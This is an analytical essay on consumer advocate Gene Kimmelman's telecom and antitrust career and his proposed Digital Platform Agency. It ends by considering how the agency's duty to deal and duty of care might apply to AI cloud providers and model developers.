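# Gene Kimmelman on regulating AI: lessons from telecom and digital platforms

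## Kimmelman's career and the telecom rules he draws on

Gene Kimmelman is an American consumer advocate and antitrust lawyer who has worked for about four decades on the rules for telephone, cable and internet companies. In August 2020 he joined Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the communications lawyer Phil Verveer in proposing the Digital Platform Agency, a new federal regulator for firms such as Google and Facebook. They designed it for platforms, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so applying it to AI requires an analogy between industries. Kimmelman has long argued by such analogies, and most of his examples come from the telephone and cable networks.

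### Career

Kimmelman studied law at the University of Virginia and began as a staff attorney at Congress Watch, part of the consumer group Public Citizen. According to ProMarket's *Gene Kimmelman*, his later jobs included legislative director of the Consumer Federation of America, chief counsel of the Senate antitrust subcommittee, and vice president at Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. He held the Senate post while Congress was working towards a new telecommunications law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record *Communications Act of 1994* lists him as chief counsel on the subcommittee led by Howard Metzenbaum. He then ran public policy work at Consumers Union for 14 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gene Kimmelman*.

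During Barack Obama's first term he was chief counsel for competition policy in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, where he worked against AT&T's 2011 bid for its rival T-Mobile, according to a January 2014 PYMNTS report. The report's headline incorrectly calls him "antitrust head". After a period at the New America Foundation he became president of Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns on communications and technology policy. He succeeded Gigi Sohn, who had left to advise Wheeler at the FCC, according to Next TV's *Kimmelman Tapped to Head Public Knowledge*.

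Kimmelman returned to the Justice Department under Joe Biden. Public Knowledge announced that he would serve for a limited time as senior counselor to the associate attorney general. Harvard Kennedy School's *Technology and Regulation Program Fellows* instead lists him as deputy associate attorney general from January 2021 to August 2022, overseeing the Antitrust and Tax Divisions.

Several online biographies of Kimmelman are out of date. The Federation of American Scientists still lists him at Public Knowledge, and the American Antitrust Institute's *Gene Kimmelman* lists him at Yale and Harvard in its heading but at New America in its text. The evidence is stronger for the Harvard post, since a Harvard video of 20 October 2025 introduces him as a senior research fellow. Harvard also lists him as a fellow at Yale's Tobin Economic Policy Center, but its wording has not changed since a Harvard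 seminar notice of April 2024, so the Yale post may have lapsed.

### The FCC and common carriage

The FCC is an expert agency, a specialised regulator with its own staff and the power to make and enforce rules for one industry. Congress created it in the Communications Act of 1934 to secure, among other things, a national telephone service with "adequate facilities at reasonable charges". Five commissioners vote on its rules, and the president's party normally holds three seats.

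Title II of that Act contains the rules of common carriage, the legal duty of a network to serve anyone who asks on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The duty is older than the Act, and Congress extended it to telephone companies in 1910. In the monopoly era, a carrier filed a public price list, called a tariff, with its regulators, and every customer paid the listed price. The regulators set prices that covered the carrier's costs plus a fixed return on its capital.

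In the early 1990s, a small company that wanted to sell dial-up internet access needed ordinary telephone lines so that its subscribers' modems could call the company's modems. The local telephone company might have had plans for its own online service, and therefore a reason to refuse, but as a common carrier it had to provide the lines. In his February 2015 House testimony, *Testimony of Gene Kimmelman*, Kimmelman credits this guarantee with the growth of competing internet providers in those years.

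### The Bell breakup

Before 1984, AT&T, known as the Bell System, provided more than 80% of American telephone service. It owned 22 local operating companies, the long-distance network that joined them, and the factory that made the telephones. Any rival in long distance or equipment had to go through AT&T's local lines to reach a customer, which gave AT&T bottleneck power.

The FCC loosened AT&T's hold gradually, as Kramer (2022) details in *A Lesson from the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, a paper for Public Knowledge. In 1968 the FCC ruled on the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a mobile radio, and held that customers could attach their own devices if the devices did not harm the network. AT&T responded by requiring a "protective" box between the network and any outside device, and charged a monthly fee for it. In 1975 the FCC finally made the box unnecessary by prescribing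 a standard plug.

Kimmelman has drawn a lesson from this episode about how to regulate. In his January 2015 Senate testimony, also titled *Testimony of Gene Kimmelman*, he pointed out that Carterfone began as a ruling on a single device, and that the FCC soon found it unworkable to judge equipment case by case, so it wrote general rules for attachments. Answering machines, fax machines and dial-up modems followed, and by his account the modern internet depended on them.

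Long distance went less smoothly. Around 1960 the FCC let companies build private radio networks between their own offices, and later it let specialised carriers sell such links to others. One of these carriers, MCI, found a way for ordinary telephone customers to dial into its network and call anywhere. The FCC tried to stop this kind of expansion, but a federal appeals court overruled it. Even then, the Bell companies gave MCI and similar carriers worse connections than they gave AT&T.

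Despite the rules, AT&T still had a motive for doing this because it owned both the local lines and the long-distance business that competed with MCI. The Justice Department sued in November 1974 to break the company up, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional ones. The court's decree required the regional companies to offer every long-distance carrier access equal in "type, quality, and price" to AT&T's, and barred them from long distance and equipment manufacture. Much of the detail came directly from the FCC, which had spent 14 years working out the boundary between telephone service and data processing.

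Kramer concludes that neither body would have succeeded alone, and an earlier case gives him some support. The government sued AT&T in 1949, before the FCC had done any of this work, and settled seven years later with the company's structure intact. He concedes that the politics of the two suits differed greatly, so the comparison proves little by itself. His account also gives the appeals court a large role, since the FCC might have kept MCI in its niche without the court's intervention.

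In *Antitrust and Economic Regulation*, Kimmelman and Mark Cooper call antitrust law and economic regulation "essential and complementary", and think it naïve at best to suppose that policy does not shape economic outcomes. Cooper, who also co-wrote other work with Kimmelman, was research director of the Consumer Federation of America.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The breakup left each regional company with a monopoly over the lines into homes. Congress set out to end these monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which placed three main duties on the incumbents. They had to connect their networks with competitors' networks, let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed company, and lease parts of their networks to newcomers at low regulated rates. A newcomer could then rent the wire to a house and the switching equipment behind it, and sell telephone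 service under its own name.

The leasing duty caused nearly all the trouble. The FCC wrote broad leasing rules in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and the courts repeatedly found that it had not justified them.

Kimmelman was an early critic of the results. He told the House Judiciary Committee in his prepared testimony of June 1999 that Congress should address the Act's shortcomings. In his statement to the Senate in April 2005 he opposed the mergers of SBC with AT&T and of Verizon with MCI, in which two regional Bell companies bought the largest independent competitors they had. His fullest verdict came a year later. Kimmelman, Cooper and Herra (2006), in *The Failure of Competition Under the 1996 Telecommunications Act*, reported that telephone companies still had 85% of local subscribers and cable operators 72% of the pay-television market. The average monthly cable bill had risen 86% since 1995,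 almost four times the rate of inflation. (Per channel the rise was 64%, but they preferred the larger figure because customers had to buy the whole bundle.)

They blamed politicians, regulators and antitrust officials for lifting ownership limits too early and approving mergers because they expected competition that never came. They took no position on whether the Act was badly designed or badly carried out. Nine years later, in his January 2015 testimony, Kimmelman viewed the Act more favorably, presenting it as a model for Congress because it left the FCC free both to make rules and to waive them. The two positions are compatible, since a law may give an agency good tools that the agency then uses badly, but he did not dwell on the disappointing outcome in his later testimony.

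The leasing rules are more sharply disputed. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), who were at the FCC during the fight over the rules, one as deputy general counsel and the other as chief economist, argue in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* that the rules did very little good. They reason that a company renting its rival's network can profit by reselling it without inventing anything, while the owner has less reason to invest in lines it must share. In their view, the competition that mattered came from cable and wireless companies with their own networks. Nearly every American household had a landline in 1996, and about a quarter do now.

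Nuechterlein and Shelanski still call the right to keep one's number a significant success, and they regard compulsory interconnection as plainly right for the old telephone market, because a new network is worth little if its customers cannot call everyone else. Kimmelman recalled in his 2015 testimonies that the young wireless industry wanted to come under Title II, which brought rights to interconnection and telephone numbers, and that Congress granted this in 1993. The wireless companies that overtook the landline did build their own networks, as Nuechterlein and Shelanski stress, but they had a regulatory guarantee that their calls would get through.

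The evidence on leasing itself is thinner on both sides. Kimmelman and colleagues credit the new entrants of the late 1990s with leading the way in high-speed internet over telephone lines (DSL) and in internet calling, which the incumbents copied before driving the entrants out. This conflicts with the claim that renters had no reason to innovate. But the support they cite is a book chapter by Cooper, while Nuechterlein and Shelanski reason mainly from incentives. The fall of the landline also overstates what the incumbents lost, since Bell companies wholly or partly owned two of the biggest wireless carriers, Verizon Wireless and Cingular. The smartphone and mobile broadband arrived within a few years of the 2006 article, which weakens Kimmelman's case because the article warned that innovation would stop without the threat of new entry. This record strongly supports making networks connect,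 but leaves the case for making them share their equipment doubtful.

### Net neutrality and the limits of an old statute

Net neutrality rules bar internet access providers from blocking, slowing or favouring particular traffic. They apply much of the common carrier's duty to broadband, and the FCC has spent two decades trying to find the legal authority for them.

The difficulty lies in two definitions in the 1996 Act. A "telecommunications service" carries the user's information unchanged, while an "information service" lets the user store, process or retrieve information. Title II applies only to telecommunications services. Broadband arguably does both. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld the decision because the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. The FCC assumed that it could still act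 against abuses, such as the blocking of internet calls in 2005 by Madison River, a rural telephone company. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in 2010, in a case brought by Comcast. The FCC then adopted formal rules, but in January 2014, in a case brought by Verizon, the same court struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination, ruling that the FCC could not treat broadband providers as common carriers while classifying them as information service providers.

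Kimmelman, who took over Public Knowledge that same month, pressed for the obvious solution of moving broadband into Title II, and testified for it in the House on 25 February 2015. The next day, the FCC under Wheeler adopted it by three votes to two, on party lines (Savage, Frappier and colleagues, 2015, *FCC Votes to Approve New Net Neutrality Rules*). Wheeler's plan used forbearance, the FCC's power to decline to apply provisions it finds unnecessary, to leave out the parts of Title II suited to telephone monopolies, above all price regulation. When the Washington court upheld the rules in 2016, Kimmelman said in a statement for Public Knowledge that the decision should settle the dispute.

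A Republican majority at the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017. A Democratic majority restored them in April 2024, which Public Knowledge welcomed as "just the beginning". Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide the best meaning of a statute themselves and not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. On 2 January 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati applied that ruling, held that broadband is an information service, and struck the rules down.

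This history is awkward for Kimmelman's general theory of regulation. In his January 2015 testimony, he argued that a statute "captures a single moment in time" and should therefore state broad principles and leave the details to an expert agency. He cited the Cable Act of 1984 as a warning. In that act, Congress took away most of regulators' consumer protection powers and wrote detailed rules for the problems of the day. Prices rose, service was poor, and Congress reversed itself in 1992. He saw the same mistake in a draft bill by Senator John Thune, which would have banned blocking and paid priority but taken away the FCC's power to make further rules.

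He had a point about the draft, which could not have covered practices nobody had yet thought of. But Congress passed nothing, and under the flexible approach the basic protections depended on how three commissioners, and then three judges, read two definitions from the dial-up era. The bill would have banned blocking however those definitions were read. Kimmelman said in 2015 that Congress could appropriately update the Act, provided the FCC kept its rule-making power.

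Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect such grants within their limits. Kimmelman's favourite precedent, the 1993 wireless law, gave the FCC this kind of discretion by directing it to define the key terms by regulation. Even so, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati refused to let the FCC extend that law's category of commercial mobile service to mobile broadband.

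## The Digital Platform Agency and its industry codes

By 2019 Kimmelman was applying the lessons of the telephone network to Google, Facebook and Amazon. That June he argued before a House antitrust subcommittee for pairing antitrust law with regulation, and Public Knowledge issued a statement in his name about "bottleneck power" among the largest platforms. A month later, Kimmelman (2019) wrote in *Fortune* that antitrust can stop a firm from behaving badly but cannot change the economics that make these markets hard to enter. Over the next thirteen months he designed an agency based on that claim, first alone and then with Wheeler and Verveer.

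### Three papers

Kimmelman's first paper, *The Right Way to Regulate Digital Platforms* (2019), begins with the economics. Users go where other users already are (a network effect), a large platform serves each extra user at very little cost, and the data it collects makes its advertising more valuable. People also tend to accept default settings and stay with one provider, a habit economists call single-homing. A newcomer therefore starts far behind even with a better product. Kimmelman wanted a regulator that could make dominant platforms connect with rivals, stop them favouring their own services over those of companies that depend on them, and block their acquisitions. He preferred a new body, but would have accepted one inside the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department and polices deceptive business practices.

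He put his lessons from telecom in two footnotes. In one, he blamed the disappointments of the 1996 Act on "fundamental errors" in how the FCC carried it out and on misconduct by the incumbents, a more definite judgment than he and his co-authors had given in 2006. He concluded that platforms needed clear rules and quick settlement of disputes. In the other, he asked Congress to state plainly that the new law would not displace antitrust. The 1996 Act had such a clause, but he thought the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* had shown it was too weak.

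In February 2020 Kimmelman, in *Key Elements and Functions of a New Digital Regulatory Agency*, kept the three powers and added limits on them. To avoid "regulatory creep, agency capture and similar well-known weaknesses", he asked Congress to list the agency's tools precisely, and suggested that Congress could forbid it to regulate prices or ownership. The agency would decide by formal rulemaking which firms had bottleneck power, then set up a process for complaints against them. If orders to connect and not to discriminate failed, it could require functional separation, under which a platform runs its competing business at arm's length. Antitrust officials, who have few staff to monitor a company from day to day, could also ask the agency to apply its tools as part of their own cases. A firm with bottleneck power would have to submit every acquisition to the agency, however small, and the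 agency would block any that brought no clear benefit to competition.

The joint paper, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020), followed in August. It named the agency, based its authority on two common-law duties, and added codes of conduct written with industry. It also reduced the merger power to giving the antitrust agencies expert advice. Neither of Kimmelman's solo papers contains the codes. One of the three, evidently Wheeler, had earlier helped write a consumer code for the wireless industry, so the idea may have been mainly his, though Kimmelman signed on to it and defended it in public.

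### Why antitrust and the existing agencies fall short

Wheeler and colleagues call antitrust "at best a partial solution", largely because it is slow. The government filed its complaint against American Express in October 2010, and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 2018. The AT&T suit took more than nine years from complaint to breakup. The federal government began investigating Microsoft in 1990, and a court approved the final settlement in 2004. Four years later Google released Chrome, which displaced both Microsoft's browser and the rivals the case should have helped.

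The results are also hard to predict, because the courts have narrowed the antitrust laws over the past forty years. American law allows a firm to hold a monopoly unless it gained or kept it by improper means. If the government wins, a judge with no technical staff has to supervise the remedy.

A later case supports the authors' point about delay. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 and lost in 2025, by which time TikTok had become, in the judge's words, Meta's "fiercest rival", as *It's Time for U.S. Competition Regulators to Learn* recounts. But the same case counts against their argument that a better product could no longer unseat Facebook because it would lack the data that advertisers pay for. In a September 2020 Brookings webinar, *Could a New Digital Platform Agency Protect Consumers from Big Tech?*, the antitrust lawyer Leslie Overton, whose firm had Google as a client, replied to that argument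 that dominant platforms do fall, as Myspace fell to Facebook. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist who consulted for Apple and Amazon, objected that this example was a decade old. TikTok is a newer example, and it succeeded without help from an American platform regulator, though one successful entrant in a decade does not show that the market is easy to enter.

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman had two reasons for not giving the new powers to the FTC. First, the FTC already deals with product labels, funeral homes and robocalls as well as antitrust, and Congress has restricted its budget and authority when it tried to do more. Second, they thought that old agencies carry habits and precedents from industrial markets, which they called "muscle memory". The FCC has no jurisdiction over platforms. In a companion essay, *The need for regulation of big tech beyond antitrust*, they asked for "purpose-built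 federal oversight". Their agency would have three commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than two of them from the same party, and they wanted the commissioners to have technical and managerial experience.

Kimmelman himself was less attached to a new agency. He told the Brookings audience that Congress could build up an existing one by giving it the powers, money and direction, though he doubted that any had the skills. His priority was to "get the concepts right, and get the tools and skills right". Asked whether the FTC could sponsor codes of conduct by itself, he said it had tried and often failed, mainly because it lacked "a big stick".

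### The duties and the firms they would bind

Under traditional utility regulation, an agency monitors a company's costs and prices, approves some of its decisions in advance and prescribes technical standards. Wheeler and colleagues thought this too slow for software that changes every few weeks. They proposed risk management, in which the agency identifies a harmful result, requires the company to prevent it, and lets the company decide most of how to do so. They still expected opposition, since technology companies had attacked detailed rules as rigid and general ones as uncertain, and rejecting both in practice leaves no rules.

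The duty of care would be one standard for judging results. *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* illustrates it in its second appendix with the railways, which courts held responsible for foreseeing that hot cinders from their engines could set fire to barns beside the track. In 1916 a New York court applied the duty to Buick over a defective wooden wheel, even though another company had made it. A platform under this duty would have to look for privacy and security risks when it designs a product, reduce the ones it finds, and protect personal data as a trustee would.

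The duty to deal comes from cases about ferries and taverns, whose owners had to serve all travellers because they had nowhere else to go. Congress applied the same idea to the telegraph in 1860, requiring companies to transmit messages impartially in the order they arrived, and later to the telephone through common carriage. For a platform, the duty would mean open technical interfaces, data that customers can move, and limits on favouring its own products. Antitrust law imposes no duty of care and rarely imposes a duty to deal, so the authors wanted Congress to enact both.

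The duty to deal would bind only "systemically important" platforms, a term taken from the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A firm could qualify by having bottleneck power, which means that consumers rely mainly on one provider, making it prohibitively costly for other companies to reach them by another route. This definition comes from the Stigler Report, a 2019 University of Chicago study that Kimmelman co-wrote. At Brookings, Kimmelman named Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple as the kind of company he had in mind. In his solo papers, he insisted that firms should know in advance whether they qualify.

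The joint paper is vaguer about who owes the duty of care. The duty is meant to protect privacy, data security and other "critical values not otherwise protected" without unnecessarily burdening small companies. Kimmelman had been clearer when writing alone. He wrote that limits on data collection must apply broadly to be effective, while rules against discrimination need to cover only the most powerful firms.

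Other agencies would keep their existing work. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still oversee digital technology in medicine, and the Justice Department and the FTC would still bring antitrust cases. The Digital Platform Agency would advise them on mergers and investigations and monitor platforms that are under court orders. Verveer said at Brookings that the authors had deliberately left misinformation and election interference to others.

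### Interoperability and the other remedies

Kimmelman's standard example of interoperability is an order that lets Snapchat users communicate with their friends on Facebook. People could then leave Facebook without losing touch with those who stay, so a smaller network could compete on its privacy or design.

Deciding how far such an order should go is harder. Facebook's Find My Friends feature once showed people who joined another network which of their friends were already there. This helped a little, but they still couldn't reach friends who hadn't joined. A stronger rule would let users message each other across the two networks. Kimmelman did not want every feature to match, because networks differ in useful ways (he mentions Twitter's short messages) and forcing them to be alike could discourage new ideas. Scott Morton said at Brookings that a common standard ends competition over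 whatever it covers but can increase competition over everything else.

The paper's main precedent is number portability, the 1996 Act's rule that customers can keep their telephone number when they switch carriers. Carriers had to re-engineer their networks and databases to make quick transfers possible. Platforms would similarly have to build common application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another, and secure the data as it moves. Someone would also have to decide who pays. As evidence that portability worked, the paper quotes a 2020 article by William Rogerson and Howard Shelanski, the later critic of the leasing rules. They credit the FCC's 2003 rule for mobile phones with making it much cheaper to switch.

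Sharing data is harder than connecting telephone calls. The paper quotes the economist Stanley Besen, who points out that telephone companies only had to complete one another's calls, and still fought over where to connect, at what quality and at what price. Companies sharing data would also have to agree on what to share, how often and in how much detail.

Price is the most awkward of these questions for a plan that rejects price regulation. Verveer admitted at Brookings that a duty to give access eventually leads to disputes about how much to charge. Kimmelman pointed to the cable industry, where Congress banned certain kinds of discrimination and sent disputes to arbitration without giving the regulator any power over prices. Under that approach someone still sets the price, but it is an arbitrator instead of the regulator. Kimmelman conceded that the approach "didn't work as well as it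 should have" and was too slow.

Self-preferencing, the practice of favouring one's own products on one's own platform, requires finer judgments. Amazon can see which of its independent retailers' goods sell well and then offer its own version. Kimmelman thought that a phone maker that installs its own app store may just be supplying part of the phone. But he thought Amazon would probably be discriminating if it favoured its own grocer, Whole Foods, over another grocer on its marketplace. He also wanted to ban contracts that force merchants to hand over their customer data as a condition of using a platform.

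Kimmelman and his co-authors saw a conflict between privacy and competition in data practices. A platform that refuses to share its data protects its users but also keeps rivals out, while data that is shared freely may reach people who misuse it. They wanted users to be able to transfer their data securely to another company and have the first company delete it, and they expected the agency to balance privacy and competition case by case.

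### How the agency would make a code

The third appendix to *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* describes the procedure for industry codes. It centers on a Code Council, with half its members from industry and half representing the public. Members need expertise in digital technology and its effects, and they serve three-year terms, a third of which end each year. The chair alternates annually between the two sides. The Council meets at least once a month, debates in public and uses the agency's staff, but it can only make recommendations.

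Suppose a small messaging company complains that a dominant social network refuses to connect with it. The company can petition for a code, as can any member of the public. A majority of the Council or of the commissioners can also start the process. The commissioners then vote to open a consultation. The Council has up to six months to collect evidence, publish submissions from interested parties, and recommend a code. Dissenting members may attach minority reports. The agency then takes public comments for up to three months. After reviewing them, the commissioners decide by majority vote to adopt the code, reject it, or amend it line by line, and they give their reasons in public.

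An adopted code has the force of a regulation, and the agency can enforce it with injunctions and fines. The messaging company could also bring its own claim before the agency or in federal court within three years of the violation.

If the Council produces nothing acceptable, the agency writes the rule itself. It may also bypass the Council from the start. In either case it must publish a proposal, allow up to six months for comments (including the Council's), and wait at least six months before adopting the rule unless the matter is urgent. At Brookings, Kimmelman said the process was intended to give everyone an incentive to agree on standards "with just a regulatory stick over their head".

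The proposal's precedents go back to 1895, when sprinkler manufacturers and insurers met in Boston to agree on common pipe fittings. That meeting led to the National Fire Protection Association, which now has more than 275 codes and standards, including an electrical code that governments have written into law. Wheeler made the same comparison to Axios, which judged that Congress was unlikely to act on the proposal that year. The American Society of Civil Engineers does similar work for buildings. In finance, an industry body, FINRA, proposes rules for brokers and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews them. The electricity industry relied on voluntary reliability policies from 1968 until the blackout of 2003, after which Congress made such standards mandatory under federal supervision.

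Most of these industries had good reason to cooperate. Insurers lose money in fires, and no power company wants a blackout. But a dominant platform that lets rivals connect may lose customers to them. British Open Banking is a closer match, because the large banks also had something to lose. The industry wrote workable rules only after a regulator ordered it to. A first attempt to get banks to share customer data with competitors failed because the banks resisted. In 2016 the competition authority ordered the nine largest to fund a body to write common technical standards, under a trustee the authority appointed. By mid-2020 another 90 banks were following the standards voluntarily, and about 70 outside companies were using them to offer services.

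### Capture and delay

Large companies might come to control the Code Council, since they know their own systems best and can afford to send people to every meeting. Industry and public members have equal numbers, so industry could not pass a weak code without the vote of at least one public member. Kimmelman and his co-authors knew from the wireless code that requiring consensus gives every company a veto. Majority voting removes that veto, but industry members could still block any code by voting together. The main safeguard is therefore the agency's power to go ahead alone. Other safeguards are the public debates and filings, the power to subpoena documents, and the right of injured parties to sue.

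The proposal leaves open who would appoint the Council's members and how the industry seats would be divided between the dominant platforms and their smaller rivals. The Council would behave very differently if Facebook's competitors held most of those seats than if its allies did. Supervision can also weaken over time. The paper cites a 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, which found that the SEC's oversight of FINRA had varied and needed strengthening.

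Overton was more skeptical of the agency than of the Council. She reminded the Brookings panel of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines. Congress eventually abolished both. Brookings had estimated in the 1960s that the railway rules cost consumers at least $500 million a year. Wheeler dismissed the figure as old and asked what it would cost to do nothing.

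Kimmelman had given a better answer in February, when he suggested that Congress deny the agency any power over prices, since fixing rates was a large part of what went wrong with the railways. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors still reject utility regulation, but they ask Congress to make the duties "as general and flexible as circumstances permit". General duties let the agency keep up with technology, but they also give a captured agency more room to do harm. Kimmelman told a questioner who feared partisan meddling that every agency has this problem. He is right, but the FCC needed three votes to repeal net neutrality, while the proposed agency would need only two to make such a change.

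The procedure looks quick compared with an antitrust case. The Council and the public would have at most nine months between them, although the proposal sets no deadline for the commissioners' review. If the Council used all its time and the commissioners then rejected its code and started over, the process would take at least fifteen months.

The deadlines do not bind the courts. When Overton asked whether companies would litigate the agency's decisions for years, Kimmelman answered "Absolutely". He argued that even a contested proposal would give the market an "objective standard" to work towards. The long court fight over the FCC's leasing rules offers little support for this claim. He was more convincing when he recalled that the FCC had worked out how to connect rival networks during the AT&T suit. An agency could likewise start opening platform markets while antitrust cases were pending.

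### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union took a more direct approach in its 2022 Digital Markets Act, which sets ex ante obligations for large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", with no industry council to draft them. According to CSIS's *Guarding the Gates*, the law covers 23 services from seven companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta. Fines can reach 20% of a company's worldwide turnover.

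Kimmelman praised it in a talk at Harvard that October. In *Former DOJ Official Gene Kimmelman Talks Digital Market Regulation*, Goldston and Lourenco quote him as calling such laws "a welcome pushback against the tendency to monopolize these key markets". He expected the companies to follow the rules outside Europe too, because they "can't run two fundamentally different businesses", and thought the results would influence American policy. The first prediction has held up poorly in at least one important case. When Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU.

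Direct rules have not produced results especially quickly either. The European Commission reported in 2026 that many practical benefits for businesses and users had begun to appear in 2025, two years after the date it gives for the law's entry into force. The Commission was assessing its own work. Kimmelman returned to the subject in October 2025 at a seminar that Harvard Kennedy School advertised with the subtitle "Success or Failure?"

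## How far the design carries over to AI

### Kimmelman's record on AI

Kimmelman has said little in public about regulating AI. The three articles ProMarket lists under his name concern platforms, antitrust rules and Google's hold on default search settings. In his Harvard programme he has spoken on antitrust and the Digital Markets Act, but Harvard Kennedy School lists the "Big AI" session under Wheeler and a colleague. He came closest to the subject in February 2026, when he and Wheeler sat on the panel *Has Antitrust Enforcement Tamed the Tech Giants?* (2026). One of the panel's two advertised questions was how to promote competition in a world "increasingly driven by generative artificial intelligence".

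The joint paper of August 2020 discusses AI for only a few paragraphs. Wheeler and colleagues borrow the term "AI Lock-in Loop" from the technology analyst Azeem Azhar for a cycle in which data improves a company's AI, the AI improves its products, and better products bring in more data. A factory eventually runs into rising costs, but a company can reuse the same data, and using it creates more. Wheeler and colleagues fear that AI will entrench the platforms, but they do not treat it as a product that needs its own rules.

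Applying Kimmelman's design to AI companies therefore means inferring from his work on platforms, and he has not endorsed the applications that follow.

The Lock-in Loop has described search better than chatbots. OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a social network when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and it had trained its models largely on text written by other people. In the government's search case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta accepted that the search market had been "frozen" for over ten years but found generative AI "highly competitive", with new entrants and access to billions of dollars, according to the California Lawyers Association. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) notes that Google still dominates search. A newcomer to AI can get by without a platform's data, but it needs enormous numbers of computers, which it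 usually has to rent.

### A cloud company that competes with its customers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to AI developers and also build their own models. AT&T was in the same position when it sold local connections to MCI while competing with it in long distance. A cloud company could give its own researchers the newest chips first, charge outside developers more for the same work, and study its customers' usage to guess what they will release next. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi consider the risk that firms will extend their power from one concentrated layer of the AI supply chain to another. FTC staff raised a related concern in January 2025, reporting that partnerships between the three cloud companies and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for the developers to leave and give the cloud companies sensitive information about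 them.

Under Kimmelman's design, the agency could ban this discrimination. If the ban failed, it could order functional separation, which would require the cloud business to treat the company's own AI laboratory like any other customer. He had made a similar complaint about Amazon, which can see what its independent retailers sell.

But the agency would first have to decide that the duty to deal applies. The 2020 paper defines bottleneck power as control over a route to consumers. A cloud company mainly sells an input, which a developer can buy elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for some years, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle, Google and Amazon. The definition fits better where the cloud company also sells AI models to its business customers, both its own and other developers'. A business that already keeps its data with one cloud company has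 good reason to choose from the models sold there, so a developer whose models are left out could lose real sales.

Scarcity is a bigger problem. A telephone company can usually connect one more caller at very little cost, but a chip that is training one model cannot train another. The 2020 paper contrasts industrial goods, which only one user can have at a time, with data, which many can share. Computing power is like the industrial goods, so a duty to serve all comers needs a rule for rationing it. Oil pipelines, which are common carriers, reduce every shipper's share when orders exceed capacity. That works for oil, but a developer that needs 10,000 chips and gets 6,000 may finish its model too late to compete.

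The telecom record also gives reason for caution about investment, since critics of the 1996 leasing rules argued that a company has less reason to build what it must share. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank sceptical of antitrust action against large technology firms, argues in *Antitrust and AI* (2025) that the incumbents are investing in AI's growth, not trying to stifle it. It cites Meta's plan to spend $60 billion on AI in 2025 and Google's plan to spend $75 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure. These figures support both sides, because they show that the incumbents are expanding the supply of computing, but also that few companies could afford to build enough of their own to do without them.

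A ban on discrimination would probably deter less investment than the leasing rules did. The Bell companies never wanted to lease their lines to rivals, whereas cloud companies' business is renting out computers, so that part of the duty carries over well. An obligation to supply capacity on demand would be a poor fit, because someone would have to ration chips and set their price, and Kimmelman wanted to keep his agency out of price regulation.

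Antitrust courts can impose similar rules, but slowly. In March 2026, Kimmelman gave a talk on whether the government could break up a large technology company. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) advertised the talk as focusing on the case over Google's advertising technology. The Justice Department filed that case in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema found an illegal monopoly in April 2025. In September 2026 she made public her reasons for refusing a breakup, calling it "neither realistic nor needed". Gallaher (2026) explains in *Google Ad Tech Remedies Show Need for Legislation* that Brinkema instead barred Google from forcing publishers who use its ad server to use its ad exchange too, and ordered it to connect both to open-source software through which rival exchanges can bid. Gallaher, who works at Public Knowledge, thinks this stops well short of preventing future abuses. The judge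 reached the kind of order that Kimmelman wanted an agency to make more than three and a half years after the case was filed.

The duty to deal fits AI developers less well than it fits cloud companies. The lead in AI models has passed back and forth between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a contested code could take fifteen months under the 2020 procedure. By then a different company might control the bottleneck, or no company might. AI developers also have no standard service to connect. Telephone networks could hand calls to one another because a call is the same on every network, but two models give different answers to the same question. The nearest equivalent to letting customers keep their telephone numbers would be a right to take their chat history and settings to another company, though these may not work as well with a model that handles them differently.

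### A developer releasing a dangerous model

The duty of care would apply to a different kind of case, such as a developer discovering before release that its new model is very good at finding software flaws, which companies could repair but criminals could exploit. Under the 2020 design, the agency would name the result to avoid, such as helping an unskilled attacker shut down a hospital, and let the developer choose how to avoid it. The developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, check who its customers are, or give defenders access some months before everyone else. A code could then specify which tests a developer must run and what evidence it must keep.

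American courts often decide how much care is enough with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party that omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For example, a safeguard might cost $10 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion. If the chance of that loss is 2%, the expected harm is $20 million and the developer should pay for the safeguard. The developer would not be negligent for leaving it out if the chance were 0.5%, because the expected harm would then be $5 million.

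In the 2020 paper's railway example, a court could estimate the risk from hot cinders by looking at how often trains had set fire to barns. A developer releasing a new kind of model has no such history, and two competent experts may disagree about P, the probability of harm, by a factor of a hundred. An agency has an advantage over a court here because it can require tests before anyone is harmed and compare results across companies. It still has to set a standard with poor evidence, and the general wording of the duty does not make that easier.

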